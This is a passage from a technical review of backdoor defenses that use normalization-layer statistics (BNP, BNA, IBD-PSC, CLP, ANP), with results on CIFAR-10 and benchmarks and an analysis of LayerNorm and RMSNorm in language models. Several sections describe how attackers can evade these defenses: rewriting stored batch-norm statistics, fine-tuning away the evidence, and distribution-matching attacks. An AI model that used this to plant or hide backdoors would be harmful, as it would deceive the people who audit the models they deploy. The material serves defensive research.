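BNP removes neurons whose activations shift when a trigger is present. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) keep these neurons and undo the shift. They prove, for a simple model, that the network classifies triggered inputs correctly more often as their activations get closer to those of clean inputs.

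The model has two classes, −1 and +1, whose inputs follow Gaussians with equal spread. The trigger shifts inputs from class −1 by e on average, and the attacker wants the network to classify them as +1. The network has one hidden layer with batch norm and a linear activation, so the score for class −1 minus the score for class +1 is a linear function of the input, D(x) = q·x + r. The argument is simplest when the trigger leaves the spread unchanged.

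The network classifies most clean inputs from class −1 correctly, so their average D is positive. The attack succeeds on most triggered inputs, so their average D is negative. The trigger changes the average by q·e, which must therefore be negative. Now raise each hidden neuron's stored mean by a fraction 1 − a of the amount by which the trigger shifts that neuron. Batch norm subtracts the stored mean, so only a fraction a of the shift remains:

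```
D on triggered inputs  ~  D on clean inputs + a · q·e
```

where ~ means that both sides have the same distribution. As a rises from 0 to 1, the right-hand side falls, and with it the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies correctly. At a = 0, it classifies them exactly as well as clean ones. The full theorem also covers triggers that reduce the spread. But a network with linear activations is just a linear classifier, so the case for real networks rests on experiments.

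The practical method, Batch Normalization Alteration (BNA), first has to reconstruct the trigger. For every pair of classes, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean images of one class to the other. A pair that needs an unusually small change suggests a backdoor. If there is no such pair, the defender leaves the model unchanged.

Otherwise, the defender adds the estimated trigger to clean images and compares each neuron's histogram of activations with and without it. Gradient descent then adjusts the mean and standard deviation in each batch-norm layer, along with upper and lower limits on each neuron's output, to make the two histograms as close as possible. The trained weights don't change. The defender uses histograms because real activations are often not Gaussian, so matching the mean and variance might not be enough.

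The defender keeps both the original model and the corrected copy. If the original predicts a class that the search did not flag as a target, the defender accepts that prediction. If it predicts a flagged class, the defender also runs the image through the copy. When the two predictions disagree, the defender treats the image as triggered and uses the copy's prediction.

Li and colleagues tested BNA on CIFAR-10 with 100 clean images per class. BNA reduced the ASR from 82–99.9% to 0.3–2.3% across six kinds of trigger, each tested in an all-to-one and an all-to-all version. The corrected system assigned 84–89% of triggered images to their true class. Clean accuracy fell by about one point for all-to-one attacks but by up to 4.9 points for all-to-all attacks, where every class is flagged and the copy therefore has to check every image. With only ten clean images per class, BNA still reduced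 the ASR of a BadNets attack to 1.85%. Two of the six competing methods reduced it below 3%, but both lost more than 25 points of accuracy.

BNA did less well when the trigger covered the whole image. Against Blended, the ASR was still 12.83%. Against SIG, which overlays a wave pattern, the ASR fell to 1.58%, but the model classified only 34% of triggered images correctly. The trigger still made the model misclassify most images, though rarely as the attacker's class, and the ASR counts only images assigned to that class.

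BNA overwrites the running statistics but does not use them as evidence of a backdoor. Instead, it compares histograms of the activations the network produces on clean inputs and on inputs with the estimated trigger. The method needs only a way to shift and scale each neuron, and Li and colleagues point out that a defender can insert a batch-norm layer into a trained network that has none. The trigger search is the hard part to transfer to language models, because gradient descent can adjust pixels by small amounts, but a text trigger is a sequence of discrete words.

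### Scaling up the gain and bias

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect triggered images as they arrive, without removing the backdoor. It multiplies the gain γ and bias β by 1.5 in the last few batch-norm layers and measures the model's confidence in its original prediction. In a backdoored model, scaling more layers lowers this confidence for clean images but hardly changes it for triggered ones. In a clean model, the confidence drops at about the same rate for both.

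They support this with a theorem showing that if the features at a layer follow a mixture of Gaussians, scaling up γ and β enough makes the features so large that the network predicts the target class for any input. The network already predicts that class for a triggered image, so the label stays the same, while the label of a clean image from another class changes. Scaling a single layer may require an unreasonably large factor, so in practice they scale several layers by a small factor.

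The defender needs 100 clean images to decide how many layers to scale. They scale one more layer at a time, starting from the end of the network, until the model gets over 60% of these images wrong. They then make five versions of the model. The first has that many scaled layers, and each later version has one more than the version before it. For a new image, they average the five versions' confidence in the original model's prediction and flag the image if the average exceeds 0.9.

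Hou and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one. The average AUROC over seven attacks was 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on a traffic-sign dataset and 0.990 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

The theorem implies that clean images from the target class should also keep their label and so trigger false alarms. The method flagged 69% of such images under WaNet and 18% under Blended, but only 0.2% under BadNets. Under BadNets, the model's confidence in their label fell and its predictions shifted towards other classes, which Hou and colleagues call unexpected. The method therefore raises fewer false alarms on these images than the theorem predicts, for reasons that remain unclear.

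LayerNorm has a gain and a bias, and RMSNorm has a gain, but this defense does not carry over to them directly because it also depends on how batch norm behaves at inference. The next batch-norm layer subtracts and divides by fixed stored values, so larger features stay large. LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the size of the current input, which undoes any uniform increase. Nothing undoes the increase after a language model's last normalization layer, but scaling that layer's gain and bias by 1.5 multiplies all the output scores by 1.5, at least in the usual case where the output layer has no bias. The model then becomes more confident in the same answer, for both clean and triggered inputs. A version for language models would have to scale something else, or scale the gain and bias unevenly.

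### Measuring sensitivity without data

The group behind BNP also developed a defense that uses no data at all. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues start from the idea that a small trigger must cause a large change in a backdoor neuron. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. The exact constant of a channel deep in a network is hard to compute, but it has an upper bound:

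```
Lip(channel k of layer l) ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1})
```

Here w_k holds the channel's own weights, and σ(W_i) is the largest factor by which layer i's weights can stretch a vector. ReLU adds no factor because it never enlarges the difference between two inputs. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so comparing their own weights is enough to rank them. Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) arranges each channel's filter as a matrix W_k, computes σ(W_k), and prunes every channel whose σ(W_k) is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean. BNP applies the same rule to its divergences.

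When batch norm follows the convolution, Zheng and colleagues merge the two into one linear layer. They do not spell out which batch-norm quantities end up in the bound, but these follow from the formula for inference:

```
y = [ γ / √(σ̃² + ε) ] · w·x  +  [ β − γμ̃ / √(σ̃² + ε) ]

score of channel k = |γ_k| / √(σ̃_k² + ε) · σ(W_k)
```

The second bracket is constant, so it does not affect how strongly the output responds to the input. CLP therefore uses the gain and the stored variance, but not the stored mean or the bias.

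A trigger inflates the stored variance of a backdoor neuron, which raises the neuron's divergence in BNP but lowers its score in CLP. In the earlier worked example, 10% poisoning raised the variance from 1 to 3.25, which would cut the CLP score by about 45% for the same weights and gain. CLP succeeds when the weights and gain of backdoor neurons are large enough to outweigh this reduction.

They usually are. With 10% poisoning, CLP reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% on CIFAR-10, and from 97.47% to 1.89% on Tiny-ImageNet, losing about one point of accuracy or less. In tests at 1%, 5% and 10% poisoning, the highest remaining ASR was about 10%, for the clean-label attack. (The text gives this as the result for 1% and the table as the result for 10%, and the table's labels appear to be swapped.)

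Four of the undefended CIFAR-10 networks have exactly the same accuracy and ASR in this paper and the BNP paper, so they are probably the same networks. This allows a direct comparison of the ASR remaining after each method.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | CLP, no data | BNP, 500 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 1.38% | 1.60% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 1.06% | 0.72% |
| Blended | 1.90% | 2.71% |
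| Input-aware | 9.88% | 0.64% |

On three of the four attacks, comparing the stored statistics with clean data (BNP) was barely better than examining the model file alone (CLP). The clear exception was the input-aware attack, where the gap was similar on Tiny-ImageNet (8.70% for CLP and 0.60% for BNP).

CLP's threshold, u, is harder to set than it appears from these results. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny-ImageNet, but found that the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the other architectures. They generally recommend 3 to 4. A defender without data cannot check how much a given threshold reduces clean accuracy.

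The weights part of the score can be computed for any network. For a hidden unit in a transformer's MLP, it would use the unit's incoming weights, which can be multiplied by the gain of the preceding normalization layer. That layer also divides by the size of the current input, but this affects all the units equally and so does not change their ranking. The results on images do not show whether backdoor neurons in language models have unusually large weights.

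### Perturbing neurons

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), one of the methods BNP was compared with, also looks for sensitive neurons, but it tests them by changing the network. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ within a set limit to maximize the error on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network, and most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's target class, even though no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang argue that backdoor neurons are nearly inactive on clean images and that the right perturbation activates them.

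To find these neurons, ANP gives each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solves

```
min over m:  0.2 · L(m·w, b) + 0.8 · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)
```

where L is the loss on clean images and δ and ξ stay between −0.4 and 0.4. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second favours masks that keep it accurate under the worst perturbation. The defender then prunes neurons whose mask ends below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so 500 images are enough to fit the masks.

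Batch norm breaks this procedure if it sits between the weights and the nonlinear function. Write the original pre-activation as a = w·h + b, where h is the output of the previous layer. The perturbed one is

```
a′ = (1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b

(a′ − mean(a′)) / std(a′) = (a − mean(a)) / std(a)
```

The bias is the same for every image, so subtracting the mean removes it, however much ξ has changed it. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the factor 1 + δ, so the layer's output is the same as before, apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε. This holds when the layer computes its statistics from the current batch, as in training, but with fixed stored statistics the perturbation would change the output. Wu and Wang therefore perturb γ and β, which the layer applies after normalizing, and they put the masks there too.

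On CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, ANP brought the ASR below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth, and lowered accuracy by 1.47 points on average. The outcome depends on how many steps the defender uses to search for the worst perturbation. Against Blended, one step left an ASR of 0.46%, while ten steps left 31.34%. Wu and Wang attribute the worse result to the large limit on δ and ξ, which makes so many neurons sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out.

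Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, showed that with ten clean images the perturbed network's errors no longer pointed to the target class, and pruning worked much less well. In a small VGG network, they could hardly find a threshold that both removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy, because pruning at the batch-norm layer cuts off an entire channel. Their method masks individual weights instead. When Li and colleagues applied ANP to a network without a backdoor, its accuracy fell by almost 19 points, so using ANP is a considerable risk for a defender who is unsure whether a backdoor exists.

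ANP needs the batch-norm gain and bias only because batch norm cancels the original perturbation, which was applied to a neuron's weights. A standard transformer MLP has no normalization layer between a hidden unit's weights and the nonlinear function, so a defender could perturb the weights directly, as Wu and Wang first intended.

### What each method takes from the layer

The table includes BNP for comparison. PBP has two rows because its description and its equation differ.

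| Method | Quantity used | Data needed | Does it exist under LayerNorm or RMSNorm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP | Running mean and variance | Small clean set | No |
| PBP, as described | Running mean and variance | Clean labelled set, 1% to 10% of the training data | No |
| PBP, as in its equation | Mean and variance of live activations | Same | Yes, the defender can measure them |
| BNA | An adjustable shift and scale for each neuron | 10 to 100 clean images per class, plus an estimated trigger | Not for each MLP neuron, but the defender can add them |
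| IBD-PSC | Gain and bias | 100 clean images | Gain in both, bias only in LayerNorm; later layers undo uniform scaling |
| CLP | Gain and running variance, with the weights | None | Gain yes, running variance no |
| ANP | Gain and bias, in place of the weights | About 500 clean labelled images | Not needed, since the defender can perturb MLP weights directly |

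## When the stored statistics are silent or misleading

The evidence available to BNP can differ greatly between two networks with the same backdoor, because the running statistics depend on when each network trained on triggered images, how many there were, and any later changes to the file.

### How quickly the record fades

At the default momentum of 0.1, the layer's stored mean and variance each have a weight of 0.9^k after k more batches.

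If training continues on clean images and the network's weights barely change, the divergence for the backdoor neuron in the earlier worked example, at 10% poisoning, shrinks quickly.

| Clean batches since the last poisoned one | Weight of the old record | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.078 |
| 22 | 0.098 | 0.010 |
| 44 | 0.0097 | 0.00013 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁹ |

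With 500 independent clean values, the noise is about 0.002, so the signal falls below the noise after about 30 batches of 128 images. A single pass through CIFAR-10 takes 391 such batches.

A backdoor can last much longer than the batch-norm statistics that reveal it. Xu and colleagues applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, all of which train on clean images, to CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of backdoor, including Blended and Refool. Only one of 69 attempts brought the ASR down to 5% or less. Unless someone freezes the batch-norm layers, this kind of training overwrites their statistics. A company could therefore download a backdoored model, adapt it to its own clean data and publish it with a working backdoor but without the evidence that BNP needs.

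PyTorch can keep a plain average of all batches instead of a moving one. After 10,000 poisoned batches, 100 clean ones would then reduce the poisoned batches' weight by only 1%. But a plain average includes batches from early in training, when the network was very different, so benign neurons would diverge more.

### The same function with different statistics

At inference, batch norm applies a straight-line function to each channel, with slope γ̃/σ̃ and offset β̃ − γ̃μ̃/σ̃, if σ̃ includes the small constant ε. The layer stores four numbers per channel, but the line depends only on these two. Anyone can therefore replace the stored mean and standard deviation with any other μ and σ (with σ above zero) and compensate with the gain and bias:

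```
γ = γ̃ · σ/σ̃
β = β̃ + γ̃ · (μ − μ̃)/σ̃
```

Substituting these values gives the same slope and offset. Zheng and colleagues describe this change in their appendix, but their printed offset leaves out the gains that should multiply μ̃/σ̃ and μ/σ, so using it would generally alter the network.

In the worked example, the backdoor neuron has a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored standard deviation of about 1.80. Suppose its gain is 1 and its bias is 0. An attacker can change the stored mean and standard deviation to the clean values, 0 and 1, and set the gain to 0.555 and the bias to −0.277. A triggered input of 5 still produces an output of 2.50, as before, but the divergence is now zero.

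Networks that compute the same function can have different running statistics, so no test of a network's outputs could show that someone had rewritten those statistics. Zheng and colleagues concede that BNP would not detect the backdoor neurons after such a change. An attacker could also give useful neurons a large divergence, so that BNP prunes those instead.

BNP's signal therefore counts as evidence only if whoever released the model did not alter the stored statistics. That assumption is reasonable when an honest developer trained on a public dataset that someone else had poisoned, but poor when the attacker supplied the model.

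Honest developers also change the stored statistics. Many merge batch-norm layers into the preceding convolutions to make a finished model faster, which removes the statistics. Others recompute them after training, as Wu and Johnson suggest. Recomputing them on the original poisoned data makes them more accurate, but using clean data removes the backdoor signal.

Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) does not have this weakness. Its score uses the gain divided by the stored standard deviation, which is the slope of the line, and the rewriting leaves the slope unchanged.

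### Backdoors made by editing weights

Zheng and colleagues did not test weight-editing attacks, arguing that such attacks require a very powerful attacker. BNP's results on them would depend on how the edit changes the network's response to clean images.

If an edit leaves a neuron's responses to clean images unchanged, its stored statistics still describe those responses correctly, so the divergence is close to zero no matter how strongly the neuron now responds to the trigger. An attacker who wants to preserve clean accuracy has reason to make this kind of edit.

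A cruder edit might turn an existing neuron into a trigger detector. This would probably also change the neuron's response to clean images, while the stored statistics would still describe its behavior before the edit. That mismatch might lead BNP to prune the neuron, even though the statistics never included a triggered image. The attacker could prevent this by updating the statistics on a few dozen batches of clean images.

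### Lower poisoning rates

Zheng and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | 1%, no defense | 1%, BNP | 5%, no defense | 5%, BNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 95.03 / 99.94 | 92.22 / 2.16 | 94.29 / 99.99 | 93.61 / 0.67 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.75 / 88.57 | 93.16 / 7.99 | 94.26 / 92.78 | 93.99 / 5.64 |
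| Clean-label | 88.96 / 4.73 | 88.03 / 0.84 | 95.53 / 92.23 | 94.65 / 12.06 |
| WaNet | 94.76 / 46.82 | 94.64 / 1.24 | 94.00 / 94.55 | 94.17 / 1.78 |
| Blended | 94.17 / 99.62 | 92.89 / 2.44 | 94.53 / 81.33 | 93.37 / 9.21 |
| Refool | 93.08 / 99.59 | 90.99 / 21.22 | 94.35 / 97.98 | 92.30 / 2.08 |
| Input-aware | 93.22 / 64.00 | 93.17 / 4.19 | 92.70 / 65.50 | 92.74 / 2.14 |

BNP left a substantial backdoor in two cases, Refool at a 1% poisoning rate (21.22% attack success rate, or ASR) and the clean-label attack at 5% (12.06%). A lower poisoning rate can also weaken the attack itself. Even without a defense, the clean-label attack did not work at 1%, and WaNet was much weaker at that rate. The undefended figures for Blended at 1% look like a copying error, because they match those at 10% almost exactly and the ASR is far higher than at 5%.

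The remaining ASR does not rise steadily as the poisoning rate falls. Refool, for example, had a lower ASR after BNP at 5% poisoning than at 10%. This is plausible because BNP sets its threshold relative to the rest of the layer, so it can detect a weak signal that exceeds the noise. In the worked example, the signal still exceeds the noise at 1%.

BNP lost more clean accuracy at lower poisoning rates. Averaged over the seven attacks, the loss was 0.40 points at 10% poisoning, 0.69 at 5% and 1.27 at 1%. The threshold probably explains this. A few backdoor neurons with very large divergences raise the layer's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the threshold, which keeps benign neurons below it. When those divergences shrink, the threshold falls and BNP prunes more of the benign neurons.

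At a poisoning rate of 0.1% the problem would be more basic, because the moving average is about as precise as a plain average over 2,400 images, and only two or three of those would contain the trigger. Zheng and colleagues did not test rates below 1%. *BackdoorBench*, which tested rates down to 0.1%, suggests that the activation distributions BNP and EP rely on change with both the trigger and the rate. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, which tested only 1%, 5% and 10%, found that the rate made little difference to most defenses, which is consistent with a signal that is still above the noise at 1%.

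There is also some direct evidence that individual neurons still respond to the trigger at 1%. *BackdoorBench* fed networks equal numbers of clean and triggered images and found the images that activated each neuron most. For each layer, it then recorded the highest share of triggered images in any neuron's set. This share was generally larger in the architectures where the attack succeeded more often. In VGG-19, which has no residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), the share was sometimes low even in the last layers. A high share shows that at least one neuron responds strongly to the trigger, but not that pruning this neuron would remove the backdoor.

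### Attacks that reduce the difference

An attacker who controls training can also penalize the network for responding differently to clean and triggered images. Zheng and colleagues tried this with BadNets at four penalty strengths. Training failed at the two strongest. At the other two, the attack reached ASRs of 100% and 75.30%, which BNP reduced to 0.32% and 0.24%.

BNP did much worse against two existing attacks that have the same goal but use different distance measures. One uses maximum mean discrepancy and the other uses Wasserstein distance, both of which compare whole distributions.

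| Attack | No defense | EP | BNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 87.51 / 98.48 | 86.34 / 3.26 | 86.90 / 36.15 |
| Wasserstein distance | 92.12 / 100 | 90.88 / 24.65 | 90.88 / 37.40 |

These attacks did not completely conceal the backdoor, since BNP still reduced the ASR by well over half. EP did far better against the first attack, possibly because it measures the shape of a distribution, while BNP uses only the mean and variance. Two humps can remain visible in the shape even when the attack has brought them so close that little divergence remains.

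Both attacks also reduced the network's clean accuracy, to 87.51% and 92.12%, compared with about 94% for most of the other attacks. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the added constraint makes training harder. A defender could notice the loss only if they knew what accuracy to expect from a clean network. An attacker who controls the file can instead rewrite the statistics, which is more effective against BNP and does not reduce accuracy.

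### Clean images that differ from the training data

The defender's own images can also make benign neurons diverge. Zheng and colleagues respond to this concern by citing their test with 10% distorted images, which used four kinds of distortion on a network with a BadNets backdoor.

| Distortion | EP | BNP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.88 / 0.86 | 93.60 / 1.60 |
| Changed colours and 90-degree rotation | 93.62 / 0.88 | 93.56 / 1.52 |
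| Coarse black and white specks | 93.19 / 0.86 | 91.17 / 1.58 |
| Warping | 93.65 / 0.82 | 92.62 / 0.96 |
| Artificial snow | 93.23 / 0.93 | 90.99 / 0.95 |

They conclude that both methods remain effective. That is true of the ASR, but BNP loses nearly as much accuracy with specks as it did with snow. The test also leaves 90% of the images undistorted and covers only one attack, which BNP removes easily.

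The KL divergence is particularly sensitive to this kind of error. Suppose a benign neuron has a stored mean of 0 and variance of 1, and snow shifts its response by 5. If 10% of the clean images contain snow, the measured mean is 0.5 and the measured variance is 3.25. The worked example used the same numbers, but with the stored and measured values swapped. The benign neuron looks more suspicious than the backdoor neuron did in that example, with a divergence of about 0.66 instead of 0.28, because the formula divides by the stored variance, which is small here.

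A far smaller mismatch can do harm if it affects every image. If the defender's images shift a benign neuron by 0.15 standard deviations, the divergence is about 0.011, nearly as much as 1% poisoning produced in the worked example. When many neurons shift by different amounts, the mean and standard deviation of the layer's divergences also rise, and real backdoor neurons may no longer cross the threshold.

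BNP can also give wrong results when the clean set leaves something out. If the set contains no horses, the statistics of the horse neuron from the discussion of EP diverge just as they would if the neuron responded to a trigger in 10% of the training data.

### Results in independent benchmarks

*BackdoorBench* covers 11,492 pairings of attacks and defenses, on four datasets and four architectures. BNP could apply to only two of these architectures, because the other two, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, use LayerNorm and so have no running statistics to compare. Most defenses removed BadNets easily, but Blended resisted most defenses on all four datasets. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* found Blended and SSBA the hardest attacks to remove. BNP's poor result against Blended in that survey is therefore an extreme case of a difficulty that most defenses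 share.

The survey also found that the ASR remaining after BNP and BNP's ability to restore the correct labels of triggered images both varied considerably with the architecture. Zheng and colleagues had better results with a second architecture, a Wide ResNet, where BNP left an ASR between 0.56% and 4.30% on all seven attacks. The threshold does not explain the difference, because a lower u makes BNP prune more neurons, and the survey used u = 3 on every dataset, including Tiny-ImageNet, where the original paper used u = 4.

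BNP's great advantage in the survey was that its loss of clean accuracy hardly changed from one dataset to another, which was true of no other leading method.

Neither benchmark shows whether the stored statistics can be trusted. The survey allows for an attacker who controls the whole training process, and three of its eight attacks need that control, but none of the eight rewrites the batch-norm statistics after training. The two benchmarks also share much of their code, since the survey's experiments used the *BackdoorBench* software and its default attack settings.

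Xu and colleagues found a flaw in those settings. For WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack, the software schedules the first learning-rate reduction for when training ends, so the networks train at a high rate throughout and finish with lower accuracy than they should. BPP is also the attack that BNP did well against in the survey, probably on networks with this flaw. At a high learning rate the weights keep changing from batch to batch, so the moving average may lag further behind the final network. Nobody has tested whether this helps or harms BNP.

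### Measuring the accuracy cost against a clean control

Benchmarks usually measure how much a defense harms a backdoored network by subtracting the network's accuracy after the defense from its accuracy before. Xu and colleagues argue that this mixes up the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor with the effect the defense would have on any network. The difference in accuracy also depends on how well the backdoored network performed before the defense.

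Their remedy is a twin, a second network with the same architecture, training schedule and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. The twin goes through the same defense. If Q is clean accuracy and D the defense, then

```
reported cost = Q(poisoned) − Q(D(poisoned))
tare          = Q(twin) − Q(D(twin))
```

A tare is the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of the contents. The benchmark software does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins there were trained with ten poisoned images out of 50,000. The researchers accepted a twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) was below 5%.

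The table gives their results for BadNets on CIFAR-10, in percentage points and averaged over eleven pairs of networks. SAU and I-BAU are defenses that fine-tune the network on artificially perturbed images.

| Defense | Reported cost | Tare | Reported cost minus tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
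| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

SAU lowered the twin's accuracy by almost twice as much as the backdoored network's. The twin started about two points higher, at 93.71%, and both ended between 90% and 91%. Fine-pruning appeared to improve the backdoored network but made the twin worse.

Poisoning had already lowered the backdoored network's accuracy, and a defense may recover some of that loss, so Xu and colleagues do not read the last column as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. They could instead compare the two networks after the defense, where the twin is 0.76 points more accurate for SAU. They cannot tell from the data how much of either figure comes from removal, so they report both alongside the tare.

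The faulty training schedule made the defenses look less harmful to accuracy than they were, because it left the networks undertrained and the defenses finished the training. On the WaNet networks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD appeared to improve accuracy, but they also raised the accuracy of the backdoor-free twins by 1.84 points on average. With a corrected schedule, the same defenses lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.78 points. When the researchers used the faulty schedule for BadNets, the defenses' effect on its twins changed from a loss of 0.50 points to a gain of 2.08.

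Xu and colleagues did not test BNP. It involves no training, so it cannot improve a network in this way, but it can still prune useful neurons from a clean one. BNP's average accuracy loss rose from 0.40 points at 10% poisoning to 1.27 at 1%, and a poisoned network becomes more like its clean twin as the poisoning rate approaches zero. Much of the loss may therefore be loss that BNP would also cause in a clean network.

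The choice of threshold needs the same control. The benchmark's threshold for ANP is based on the ASR, which a real defender cannot measure. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that did not use the ASR, ANP's tare rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. Anyone who picks BNP's u from a sweep over many values could underestimate BNP's tare in the same way.

The tare matters most to defenders who do not know whether their model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected loss of accuracy is

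```
(1 − p) · tare + p · reported cost
```

At p = 1%, the average loss from SAU would be 2.69 points, nearly all of it from clean models. The published figure of 1.39 applies only when the defender is certain the model has a backdoor.

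## Why LayerNorm and RMSNorm keep no running statistics

A batch-norm layer averages each channel over a batch of examples, so it needs stored values when the network later processes one input at a time. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called features. Batch norm would average each feature over many tokens, whereas LayerNorm and RMSNorm average over all the features of one token.

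Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the first of the two. For a token with features x₁, …, x_d, LayerNorm computes

```
μ   = (1/d) · Σ x_j
σ²  = (1/d) · Σ (x_j − μ)²
y_j = γ_j · (x_j − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_j
```

where each sum runs over the features j = 1, …, d. All the features of a token share one μ and one σ, and every token has its own pair. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced to save computation, leaves out the mean:

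```
r   = √( (1/d) · Σ x_j² + ε )
y_j = γ_j · x_j / r
```

Zhang and Sennrich suspected that subtracting the mean contributes little to LayerNorm's success. In their tests, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and reduced running time by 7% to 64%. If a token's features already average zero, the two layers give the same result apart from the bias. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this to work out when RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing the model's predictions.

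Apart from the learned γ and β, these formulas use only values from the token itself. Both layers therefore perform the same computation in training and at inference, even on a single token, and need no stored averages.

### A worked example

In this example, a token has four features, (2, 4, 6, 8), and the last feature then changes to 28. Every gain is 1 and every bias is 0, and we ignore ε.

| | Features (2, 4, 6, 8) | Features (2, 4, 6, 28) |
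|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 10.49 |
| LayerNorm output | (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) | (−0.76, −0.57, −0.38, 1.72) |
| Root mean square | 5.48 | 14.49 |
| RMSNorm output | (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46) | (0.14, 0.28, 0.41, 1.93) |

The first three features are the same in both inputs, but their outputs differ because the fourth feature changes the mean and divisor used for all four. Under LayerNorm, the third output changes sign.

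Suppose a trigger caused the change from 8 to 28. The layer computes the new mean (10) and standard deviation (10.49), uses them once and discards them, so the model file doesn't change. If this happens during training, the next gradient step may change the weights, gains and biases, but the file still has no field for either statistic.

With batch norm, the same event changes the stored statistics. Suppose the fourth feature has a stored mean of 8 and a stored variance near zero. In the next training batch, 10 of 100 tokens have the value 28 and the rest have the value 8. The batch mean is 10, so at the default momentum the stored mean rises to 8.2. The stored variance rises by about 3.6.

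BNP needs a separate mean and variance for each neuron, but a running average of LayerNorm's μ and σ would give a defender only one pair of numbers for the whole layer. The defender could use that pair to detect that some tokens had unusual features, but not to identify which feature was responsible.

### What a saved layer contains

The last column counts the numbers each layer saves if it normalizes 512 features.

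| Layer | Running mean | Running variance | Gain | Bias | Numbers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch norm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,048 |
| LayerNorm | No | No | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| RMSNorm | No | No | Yes | No | 512 |

The gain exists in all three, so it might seem a natural replacement for the missing variance. But the gain starts at 1, and only gradient descent changes it. For RMSNorm, Zhang and Sennrich's gradient amounts to

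```
∂L/∂γ_j = Σ (∂L/∂y_j) · (x_j / r)
```

where L is the loss and the sum runs over the tokens in the batch. The first factor is the effect of the output y_j on the loss, and the second is the normalized feature, not the raw one.

If the layer received features ten times as large for every token, the ratio x_j / r would stay the same, and so would the outputs, the loss and the gain's gradient. The gain would therefore end training at the same value. A batch-norm layer given the larger features would store a mean ten times as large and a variance a hundred times as large.

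A feature that grows relative to the others affects the gain's gradient only in proportion to its effect on the loss, so a defender can't recover the mean or variance from the gain.

The same function can also be computed with different gains. If someone doubles a feature's gain and bias and halves the weights that the next layer applies to that feature, the model computes exactly what it did before. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) mentions that researchers can move the gain and bias into neighbouring layers altogether. An attacker can rewrite batch norm's stored statistics too, but in an untouched file they are measurements of the training data.

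### Why language models do not use batch norm

Batch norm never became standard in language models. Before transformers, most of them were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Ba and colleagues explain that the typical values inside such a network can change from step to step, so batch norm appears to need separate statistics for each position. A text longer than any in the training data would then have positions with no statistics. The original transformer, published in 2017, used LayerNorm.

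Variable length is less of an obstacle in a transformer, because batch norm can pool the tokens from all positions. *PowerNorm* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2020) does this, counting every real token in the batch as one example. Generation is still a problem, because the model produces one token at a time. In a batch of one token, each feature equals its own mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero whatever the token was. The layer must use stored statistics instead, which works well only if they resemble the batch statistics from training.

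Shen and colleagues found that batch statistics for text often do not match the running statistics. They compared an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with a transformer trained to translate German into English, both with batch norm, and measured how far each batch's statistics were from the running ones in the first batch-norm layer. The differences were orders of magnitude larger in the transformer, with extreme outliers. The gradients that pass through the batch statistics also had large outliers throughout the transformer's training, while the outliers in the image network died down. They conclude that unstable batch statistics are why batch norm does badly on text.

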